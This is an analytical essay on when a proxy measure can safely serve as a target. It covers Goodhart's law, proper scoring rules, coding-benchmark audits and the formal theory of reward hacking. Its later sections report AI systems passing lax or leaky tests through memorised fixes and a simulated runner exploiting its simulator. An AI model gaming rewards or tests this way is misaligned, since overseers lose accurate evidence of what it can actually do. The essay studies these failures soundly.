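# When a proxy measure is aligned with the goal: the conditions under which a measure can safely serve as a target

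## Measures, goals and targets

Schools, companies, governments and computer systems often guide their decisions with a number that stands in for something harder to observe, such as a test score for learning, blood pressure for health, or the money supply for inflation. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, such numbers tend to fail once people use them this way. Many do, but others keep working for decades, and whether a given one will fail depends on conditions that can often be stated in advance.

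A running coach must pick one member of a club for a race and knows only everyone's 100-metre times. Picking the fastest runner is sound for a 100-metre race. For a marathon the choice is doubtful, since sprinting and running for hours draw on different abilities. The times and the coach's rule for using them are the same in both cases, and only the race differs.

The coach's *goal*, written G, is how well the chosen runner does in the race. A goal is whatever the decision-maker cares about, whether or not anyone can observe it. The *measure*, M, is the quantity that someone observes and records, here the 100-metre time turned into a score so that higher is better. A measure that stands in for a goal without being identical to it is a *proxy*. A measure becomes a *target* when someone uses it to choose between options or to reward people or systems. An *option* is anything open to choice,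 such as a runner for the coach or a policy for a minister. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the choosing or rewarding pushes M upward. Picking the fastest of three runners applies little pressure, while picking the fastest of three thousand, or paying one runner to spend a year bringing the time down, applies much more.

When M and G are on one scale, the *discrepancy* ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the measure minus the goal, so that M = G + ξ. Suppose the club has three runners, with scores out of 100, and the coach cannot see the last two columns:

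| Runner | M | G | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Ben | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Cal | 45 | 40 | 5 |

The coach picks Ana but would have done better with Ben. All three scores are too high, but if ξ were 20 for everyone, the order by M would still match the order by G. The choice goes wrong because Ana's discrepancy exceeds Ben's by 15 points, while Ben leads by only 5 on the goal. In general, M ranks the worse of two options higher exactly when that option's extra discrepancy is larger than its shortfall on the goal. Even so, Ana's 70 on the goal beats the 62 or so that the coach could expect from picking at random. *Proxy failure* is the more serious case in which pursuing the measure eventually makes the goal worse.

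### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

Goodhart's law grew out of his own work estimating the demand for money, that is, how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates, as an economist at the Bank of England around 1970. As Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?*, a memoir, the relation looked stable for narrow money (M1) and for a broader aggregate, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge of monetary conditions. It also used the apparent stability to argue for ending direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates would provide enough control if the demand for money was predictable and responded to them. The authorities adopted this approach in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

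In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart attributed much of this to the banks, which were free to compete and offered far better interest on large deposits. At times the rates were so good that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The equation for M1, which the Bank had not chosen as its gauge, held up. Goodhart found that in most other developed countries, too, the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the aggregate the central bank used as its preferred indicator.

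He turned this into what he later called a "jocular footnote" for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his account of the phrase, he describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. He also links it to the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that people change their behaviour when the method of controlling them changes. Goodhart adds that the authorities may change their behaviour too, because they want to show that they have met the target they set.

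Goodhart concedes that the oil shock, high inflation and a property boom and bust would have disturbed some of these equations anyway. Central banks had also chosen whichever aggregate looked most stable up to that date. Such an aggregate owes part of its record to luck, so some decline was likely even if no bank had changed its conduct. But the end of a lucky run would only bring the chosen aggregate back to the level of the others. For it to become the worst of them, there must be some other cause, such as the banks' response.

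The wording that most people now quote came by way of two other writers. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, an essay on the audit of British universities, wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more it becomes an expectation. That could happen with no loss of learning, since a grade can't distinguish between students who have all honestly earned it.

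Strathern's wording is much stronger than Goodhart's. Goodhart says only that a regularity will "tend to" collapse, and he is writing about a relation between two quantities, money and incomes, that somebody uses to control one through the other. Strathern's version covers any measure, so it still applies when the decision-maker measures the very thing that matters, whereas Goodhart's does not, because there is no relation to break. Some later paraphrases don't even mention a target. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, and McIntyre (2000) compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle on the grounds that measuring a system usually disturbs it. These paraphrases miss the point of the British episode, because statisticians were already measuring the money stock before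 1971, and the equation fitted during those years.

Dan Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Goodhart cannot have meant to oppose targets in general, given the job he held. Davies later points out in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that Goodhart was one of the international advisers on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. Central banks have largely stopped targeting an intermediate quantity and now target inflation itself, which brings different problems. A thermostat targets the room temperature it measures, and that temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains a good guide for a campaign against smallpox. Davies concludes that a target should be the thing one cares about, even if a related quantity is much easier to measure, and he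 would rename "teaching to the test" as "not testing for the outcomes you want".

A reader of Davies's second essay objected that health officials can count only the smallpox cases that someone has detected or reported, and that they could lower the count by testing less. The objection is right, and it makes Davies's distinction between a proxy and the thing itself a matter of degree, but it does not make Strathern's version of Goodhart's law correct. A count that misses a steady share of cases still rises and falls with the disease. It can become misleading when the people who report cases have a reason to miss more of them. So the size of the undercount matters less than how it changes when people are under pressure to lower the count.

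### Four ways a proxy breaks

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants of the law. In its simplest setting, a decision-maker accepts every option s whose score M(s) is at least c, and raising this threshold increases the selection pressure.

In the *regressional* case, selecting for a high M also selects for a high ξ, because both contribute to the score. The runner with the fastest single time in the club is probably fast and probably also had a good day, so they will tend to run a little slower in the race.

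The *extremal* case arises when very high values of M lie outside the range in which anyone has observed how M relates to G. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds above its design limit. A reading near the top of its scale may therefore accompany far more damage than the record at lower speeds would suggest.

In the *causal* case, the decision-maker acts on the system in a way that breaks or bypasses the link between M and G. For example, a teacher can raise scores by altering the marks in the register, without teaching the students anything.

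In the *adversarial* case, a second party with its own aims acts in ways that spoil the measure. The usual example is a story from colonial India in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat the story with some reservations about its truth.

The mechanisms often occur together. The £M3 episode probably involved at least two: a regressional one, because the aggregate with the luckiest record was chosen, and an adversarial one, because banks wanted market share and had no interest in keeping the Bank's equation accurate.

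### Selecting and inducing change

The first two mechanisms can operate when the decision-maker only chooses. The causal mechanism requires someone to act on the system, and the adversarial mechanism requires another party who acts or chooses with the measure in mind. This matters because a decision-maker can use a target either to select among existing options, as the coach does with a list of old times, or to induce people or systems to change, as the coach does by promising a place on the team to whoever improves most.

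A measure that is useful for selecting people may be unsafe as a target, as resting pulse shows. Endurance training tends to slow the pulse, so a coach choosing among strangers for a long race could reasonably favour those with a slow one. The choice does not change anyone's fitness or pulse, so the coach only needs a slower pulse to go with more endurance among these people. If the coach instead rewards runners for lowering their pulse, some will train, but others could take a drug that slows the heart without improving endurance.

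Since M = G + ξ, any change in M is the change in G plus the change in ξ. If a runner's score rises by 10 points, the goal may have risen by 10, stayed the same while the discrepancy rose by 10, or fallen by 5 while the discrepancy rose by 15. Records of M and G across many runners show how the two vary together when nobody is trying to change M, but not which of these outcomes will occur when somebody is. A measure that is safe for selecting can therefore be unsafe for inducing.

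A measure can also be a poor basis for selection but a good target. In some running clubs, the slowest members may train the most because they have the most to make up. A coach who picked runners by weekly distance would then pick badly, but rewarding members for running further might well make each of them faster.

In practice the two uses overlap. A coach who picks runners once, from times they set before they knew of the race, is only selecting, but one who announces in January that June times will decide also gives the runners a reason to change what they do. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model this for a statistical prediction in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. The modeller learns from clean data, and the people who face the prediction later alter their inputs at some cost to themselves. When that cost grows with the square of the alteration, the resulting bias is proportional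 to the sum of the squared slopes, where a slope is the amount the prediction moves for each unit of an input.

A simple version shows where the squares come from. Suppose an input has slope b, a person values each point of the prediction at one unit, and altering the input by a loses them ka²/2 units, where k sets how quickly the loss grows. Their net gain is ba − ka²/2, which is largest at a = b/k. An alteration of that size moves the prediction by b²/k, so doubling the slope quadruples the distortion. This error doesn't appear in the clean data because the people in them had no reason to alter anything.

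### The question

For which measures, options and conditions, and up to how much pressure, does choosing by M give good results on G? The literature does not agree on what counts as good. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs whenever optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts a disappointing result as a failure only if the decision-maker, on learning of it, can see that a different intervention would have been right. Suppose a coach picks a runner who then runs a tenth of a second slower than in the time trial. If the coach would still pick the same runner, the result is not a failure by the second test. This test is more useful to somebody who has to act, because it depends on whether another choice would have served the goal better.

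It still leaves room for degrees. In the table above, Ana's result is 5 points below the best available and about 8 above a random draw. A coach with no other information should be glad of the 8 points, but a shortfall of 5 may be far too much for a government choosing a single policy for a whole country. Whether the measure is good enough can also depend on the amount of pressure. As the coach searches through more runners, or pays more for better times, results on the goal may keep rising, level off or fall, and a trial at low pressure does not by itself show which will happen at high pressure.

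## When the measured task is the task itself

A measure is safest as a target when getting a good score is the same thing as achieving the goal. In a 100-metre time trial, for example, winning simply means having the lowest time. In such cases the discrepancy ξ is zero for every option, including options nobody has thought of yet, so more optimization pressure cannot increase it. A high correlation between M and G does not guarantee this, because it describes only the options that somebody has examined.

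One can check whether the measure and the goal are identical by looking for a way to improve the score without advancing the goal. In the time trial, a runner might start early or cut a corner, but the rules disqualify both. Within the rules, a runner can't improve the score without advancing the goal, as long as the coach wants only a fast time. If the coach also wants healthy runners, someone who trains through an injury may improve their time while harming their health. A banned drug may also make a runner faster, in which case the stopwatch measures the speed correctly but doesn't measure whether the race was fair.

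In chess, checkmate ends the game by definition, so there is no instrument to misread. The count of captured pieces, in which a queen conventionally scores nine points and a pawn one, is only a proxy for winning, because a player can lead by nine points and be mated on the next move. But when an organiser holds a tournament to find the strongest player, the result of a game is also a proxy. A win against an opponent with a fever is weaker evidence of strength than a win against the same opponent in good health, though both count the same in the results.

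*Notes on Targeting* (2023), an essay on performance targets in New Zealand's public services, similarly distinguishes a final score from an intermediate target. It quotes the accountancy professor Don Gilling's maxim that "how the game is scored determines how the game is played" and gives the example of rugby. When tries became worth more points, the game became more open and teams scored more tries. This wasn't cheating, because scoring tries had become a better way to win. Hospital waiting times are an intermediate target, because what matters is patients' wellbeing. Ambulances have kept patients waiting before the official wait began, so recorded times improved even though patients waited just as long. A final score can't be manipulated this way, but whoever sets the points must still want the kind of play they encourage.

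A typing test shows how much the details of scoring matter. If the score is simply keystrokes per minute, anyone can raise it by hitting keys at random. Once the examiner deducts errors, the only way to raise the score is to type the passage faster or more accurately. But an employer wants someone who can type unfamiliar text, and practising one passage fifty times improves the score more than it improves that ability. Setting a new passage each time removes most of this gap.

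The driving test is the least clear of the four because whether it is a proxy depends on whose goal is considered. The examiner watches the candidate drive on real roads, which is the task itself. For a candidate who wants only a licence, passing is the goal. The licensing authority wants people to drive safely for years afterwards, and for that goal the test is a proxy. A short drive beside an examiner shows more about what a candidate can do than about what they will do late at night with friends in the car. Learning the local test routes by heart also raises the chance of passing but does little for safety on other roads.

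### Is every measure a proxy?

One could object that the strongest case never occurs. Even a stopwatch reading depends on when somebody presses the button, and nobody observes the runner's true time. The reader who pointed out that officials can count only detected smallpox cases made the general point, under *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, that we measure almost everything indirectly.

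That is correct, but some measures are riskier targets than others. Suppose hand timing has a standard error of 0.1 seconds for each runner. The standard error of the difference between two runners is then about 0.14 seconds (0.1 × √2). If one runner finishes 2 seconds ahead, the error has practically no chance of reversing the order. If the lead is 0.05 seconds and the errors follow a normal distribution, the watch will give the wrong order more than a third of the time. With the same watch, the coach can ignore the error in the first case but needs electronic timing in the second.

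In measurement science, the "target uncertainty" is the largest uncertainty acceptable for a decision. Mari and Ruffini (2018), in *An analysis of Goodhart's law toward a shared conceptual framework of measurement*, count a measurement as bad when its uncertainty exceeds that limit. They apply this standard to the thermostat, which is a counterexample to the popular wording of Goodhart's law as long as its thermometer's uncertainty is smaller than the smallest change the controller must respond to.

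Mari and Ruffini then ask what would have to be added to make the law true. They start with the "loading effect", in which an instrument disturbs what it measures. When two one-megohm resistors in series share 10 volts, each has 5 volts across it. A voltmeter that also has a resistance of one megohm lowers the voltage across the resistor it is measuring to 3.3 volts. An engineer who knows the circuit can calculate and correct for this change, but the size of the disturbance is much harder to predict when the object is a person. According to Mari and Ruffini, the danger arises when the person knows about the measurement, can change in response and has an interest in doing so.

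Those conditions seem necessary but not sufficient for the law to hold. A sprinter in a time trial meets all of them: she knows she is being timed, she can run harder, and she wants to win. Her time is still an excellent measure of how fast she ran. It would mislead only a coach who wanted to know her usual training pace. Whether a response to measurement does harm therefore depends on whether it changes the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, as well as the goal itself.

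A measurement error that is small enough for the decision is usually tolerable if nobody can control it, but even a small error can be serious if a contestant controls it, as would happen if the sprinter's brother held the watch. The reader of Davies's essay gave the example of a central bank, which is responsible for consumer-price inflation and would face obvious problems if it also compiled the inflation statistics. The price index is imperfect whoever compiles it, but the bank will find the imperfection much harder to exploit if another institution does the compiling.

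### Scoring rules that reward honesty

In sport, the rules create both the goal and the score. When a goal already exists, people can sometimes construct a measure that matches it, and probability forecasts are the best-understood case. A weather service wants its forecasters to state the probability they actually assign to rain. Nobody can observe a belief, and a single wet or dry day can't show that a forecast of 70 per cent was right. The scoring of forecasts had been in dispute for more than half a century when Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*.

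The rule now known as the Brier score gives a forecast q the loss (q − Y)², where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a loss of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right does not contain q, so the forecaster cannot change it. The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule *proper* if an honest report gives the best expected score and *strictly proper* if only an honest report does.

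Many rules that look reasonable are not proper for this purpose. The absolute error |q − Y| has the expected loss p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q. For p = 0.7 that is 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1. A third rule, the log loss, charges the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, presents all three. For someone who believes 0.7, the expected losses are:

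| Report | Brier | Absolute error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Claiming certainty instead of reporting 0.7 raises the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.30 under the Brier score, but lowers it from 0.42 to 0.30 under absolute error, so absolute error rewards exaggeration. Absolute error is still sound for a different task. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that it is strictly proper for eliciting a median. The median of a quantity that is 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0 is 1, so a forecaster who reports 1 has given the correct median, but the weather service asked for the probability.

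The Brier score also rewards gathering information. Suppose an hour with the charts would move the forecaster's probability from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. The expected loss would then be either 0.09 or 0.25, an average of 0.17, compared with 0.21 without the charts. Forecasting platforms rely on such rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, according to the survey *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

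The match between score and goal still has limits. The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the events are, so a perfect forecaster of coin tosses has an expected loss of 0.25, while a perfect forecaster of events with a probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.09. Comparing two people's scores is therefore fair only if they answered the same questions. Different proper rules can also rank the same forecasts differently. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event whose true probability is 0.7 and forecasts of 0.9 and 0.51. The forecast of 0.51 has a slightly better expected score under the Brier rule, but 0.9 does better under the spherical rule, which is also strictly proper. Forecasters get their best expected score under either rule by reporting what they believe, but an organiser who wants to rank dishonest or mistaken forecasts still has to decide which errors are worse.

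### When only the best score wins

The proof assumes that forecasters want the lowest expected loss, as they would if their pay were proportional to their scores. Most real contests instead give a prize to the top scorer. Witkowski and colleagues show how this changes the incentives, using an example with two forecasters and one event. One believes the probability is 0.8 and the other 0.9. If both are honest, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports something above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, so by her estimate her chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but her reward now depends on her rank rather than on the score itself.

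The data-science platform Kaggle holds a yearly contest to predict American college basketball games. The 2017 winner said he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Modelling his competitors did not add to knowledge of basketball.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that asking a large number of questions need not make forecasters report their true beliefs, though organisers commonly think it does. Weak forecasters exaggerate because taking a risk gives them their best chance of winning, and a strong forecaster may report less extreme probabilities than she believes. Suppose an expert rightly gives 0.9 to every event, while her rivals know nothing and report 0.5. When each forecaster reports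 the same number for every event, the best Brier score goes to whoever's number is closest to the share of events that happened. If the expert reports 0.9, she loses whenever that share is below 0.7, the midpoint between 0.9 and 0.5, but if she reports 0.7, she loses only when it is below 0.6.

With 32 events, she would win about 99.9 per cent of such contests if she were honest, so hedging gains her very little. But it has no downside for her either, and the organiser receives forecasts that are wrong by 0.2 on every question. More encouragingly, Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly truthful if each has a real chance of winning and is uncertain enough about what the other will report.

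Changing the scoring rule cannot fix the contest, because Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, without chance, can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Their solution is a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of the prize rises with their own Brier score (on a scale where higher is better) and falls with the average score of the others. In the example with 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster expects a 50.5 per cent chance if she is honest and 49.4 per cent if she reports 0.95. However, winning depends only weakly on skill, since even the best of n contestants has at most a 2/n chance. When the events are independent, the organiser can hold one lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the most accurate forecaster wins then approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

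### Proof checkers and software tests

When a computer can check a task without human judgement, how closely the measure matches the task depends on what the computer checks. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that reads a mathematical proof in a formal language and verifies every step against fixed rules. If the checker works correctly and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms in every case it covers, however many there are. If the goal is to prove that statement, acceptance is as close to the goal as a measure can get.

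The mathematician usually wants to prove something first expressed in ordinary mathematical language, and the checker can't certify that the formal statement means the same thing. Suppose someone means to state a result about all odd primes greater than 2 and writes "even" by mistake. There are no even primes greater than 2, so any claim about all of them has a valid proof. Definitions can cause subtler errors. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, because these numbers don't go below zero, and a writer who overlooks this may state something unintended. A person can often check easily whether the two versions match, since they can read a short statement and its definitions without reading the thousands of lines that prove it.

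Software tests leave much more room for the measure to differ from the goal. A test runs a program on particular inputs and compares the results with what the test's writer expected. It does not check other inputs, and it may reject correct software if the writer expected something that correct software need not do.

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark for AI coding systems, depends on such tests. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests check the fix, and others check that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems to remove unfair ones, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

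OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82 problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the description did not request, such as fixing three issues when the description gave only one. The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

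The 59 per cent figure probably overstates the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems on which a strong model kept failing, and bad tests are likely to be concentrated there. If none of the other 362 problems had a fault, the share would be about 16 per cent. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from its training data. A model with that knowledge may guess the undisclosed name and pass, so its score can rise with no gain in skill.

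OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first marked 286 tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the whole set), and a separate review by engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier independent audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

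If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80 per cent, at least 10 per cent of all tasks are both broken and passed. Some of these passes probably come from tests that are too lax. In 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the engineers judged the main fault to be tests that let incomplete fixes through. Tests can be too lax or too strict, and it's impossible to tell from a total score which error is larger.

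Even a fair test can omit much of what makes software usable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automatic and human grading in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed all of the original developers' tests 38 per cent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions by hand, including 4 that had passed, and judged that none was fit to be added to the project as submitted.

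| Problem found by hand | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were informative about whether the code did its main job, which is what they were written to check. On the other points, the code that passed was not clearly better than the code that failed, though four passing submissions were too few to reveal a modest difference. METR estimated that those four would need 26 minutes of repair on average, while the original developers typically took 1.3 hours per task, so passing code still seemed to save work. METR excluded runs in which the model had found the original solution online. Both projects also have unusually high standards,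 and the reviewers were not the people who maintain them.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), met this last objection. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes across 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 per cent of these, so a maintainer's verdict is a noisy measure too. After allowing for this noise, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt and no feedback, so newer models, or the same ones with a chance to revise, might do better.

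The maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only 1 of 27 issues. This rate is far below OpenAI's 59.4 per cent, but OpenAI sampled only problems that a strong model kept failing, and METR did not. A result of 1 in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent. For the models in METR's study, lenient grading appears to have been the larger error. Overly strict grading matters more as systems improve, because the problems they still fail increasingly include those whose tests can reject correct answers.

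## When the measure and the goal rank options alike

A measure that is 20 points too high for every runner still puts them in the right order. For choosing, the measure and the goal don't have to be equal, or even on one scale, if they agree well enough on the ranking. Agreement comes in four grades, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. *Same ranking*: M and G put all the options in the same order, with the same ties.
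2. *No reversals*: M and G never put two options in opposite orders, though one may tie options that the other separates.
3. *Same best option*: the option with the highest M also has the highest G.
4. *Better than the status quo*: the option with the highest M has a higher G than the current arrangement.

Suppose the running coach has to choose a training plan and could simply keep the current one. The table shows the goal and five possible measures:

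| Plan | G | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | M₄ | M₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Current plan | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Hill runs | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Intervals | 70 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

M₁ ranks the options in the same order as G, although it greatly exaggerates the lead of intervals. M₂ ties the current plan with hill runs but reverses nothing. M₃ reverses the order of rest and the current plan, putting rest higher, but still ranks intervals first. With M₄ the coach would choose hill runs, which are 10 points better than the current plan and 10 points short of the best. With M₅ the coach would choose rest and leave the club worse off.

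If a measure has no reversals and a single option has the highest M, that option is also the best for the goal. If several options tie for the highest M, the coach may choose the wrong one. For example, a measure that gives every plan the same score has no reversals, but it doesn't help the coach choose.

Removing options can make the two weaker grades fail, but not the two stronger ones. If injuries rule out hill runs and intervals, a coach who relies on M₃ will choose rest over the current plan, even though M₃ ranked the best of the original four options first. Adding options can make any of the grades fail.

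A high correlation between the measure (M) and the goal (G) doesn't guarantee that they rank options alike, or even that the option with the highest M is better than the status quo. Suppose 100 options have G values of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and the status quo is at 50. M equals G for every option except the one with a G of 49, which has an M of 101. The correlation between M and G is 0.98, but the option with the highest M is worse than the status quo. Correlation summarises all the cases on which somebody checked the measure (the reference distribution), whereas the choice depends only on the top case. The rankings can also agree when the correlation is low. If M were 10 to the power of G for these 100 options, the two rankings would be identical but the correlation would be only 0.19, because correlation reflects how close a relation is to a straight line.

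### Hackable rewards

The "no reversals" grade has a formal theory in reinforcement learning, where a computer system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer writes a formula that assigns a number, the reward, to each action in each situation. This formula is the proxy, and the true reward is what the designer wants. The options are *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions.

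Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write J₁(π) for the average total reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average under another. The two functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains a pair, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the functions are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen reverses no pair of policies. A proxy that gives a point for the attic alone does reverse a pair, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as all of them together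 matter no more than any one that stays in. A proxy can also score the rooms coarsely without reversing any pair. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy of one point per room reverses no pair. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

Even with the unhackable proxy, a robot that gets no reward for cleaning the kitchen may finish with only 2 of the owner's 3 points, because it gets the maximum proxy reward whether or not it cleans there.

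A proxy can no longer safely omit part of the goal once policies can involve chance. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so it averages 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. It averages 0.4 under the proxy, which ignores the kitchen, and 1.4 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

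Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives all policies the same value. The value of a policy is a sum, over situations and actions, of the reward for an action times how often the policy takes it. Because policies can act at random, these frequencies can vary smoothly. Unless the two sums weigh the frequencies in the same proportions, some small change in policy will raise one and lower the other. The result also holds for the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best one, so excluding bad policies doesn't help.

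For a finite set of policies, however, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has at least one unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently and still distinguishes some of them. Their proof gradually changes the reward function until two policies that it ranked differently first tie. At that point, no pair of policies has reversed order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one line, because otherwise a function that ties two different policies ties them all.

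The theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but not that the designer's proxy is unhackable. There may also be few unhackable proxies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues examine an environment with two situations and two actions, which allows four policies without randomness. Only 12 of the 24 conceivable rankings of these policies can come from a reward function, and any reward function that ties three of the policies also ties the fourth.

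Even with a correct reward function, the measure and the goal can rank policies differently if the system plans with an inaccurate world model, a simulation of how the world responds to its actions. The measure is then a policy's result in the simulation, and the goal is its result in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that reversals between two such models are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward function do not guarantee a model without reversals.

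### Why agreement on every pair is too much to ask

Under this definition, a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if it involves two policies that nobody would ever use. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". For example, a reward for clean dishes ranks washing up above solving climate change. This reversal is serious in theory, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore reversals that reduce true reward by less than some small amount, or weight reversals by how likely the learning process is to encounter them.

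They were strict because nobody can reliably predict which policies a learning system will try. In HalfCheetah, a long-studied simulated running task, one system discovered cartwheeling, which scored so far above earlier gaits that it broke the simulator. Reversals among the policies that a system finds early are also more dangerous than the climate example suggests. A simple policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward may appear early in training and give the designer confidence in the proxy, before further training makes the true reward fall.

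A decision-maker who only wants to know whether to replace the current policy needs a much weaker condition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to a set of two policies, the proxy's best policy and a reference policy. If the proxy ranks its best policy strictly above the reference, then the absence of hacking on this set means that the best policy is no worse than the reference on the true reward. This nearly meets the "better than the status quo" grade. The guarantee covers only the proxy's best policy, so a system that stops optimizing before reaching it could still have a policy worse than the reference.

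### The angle between a measure and a goal

Under simple assumptions, a model of incentive pay shows how much of the goal an imperfect measure will secure, which none of the grades does. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that pay for something other than the employer's objective generally fails to give the best incentives, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) sets out a version of the model without risk.

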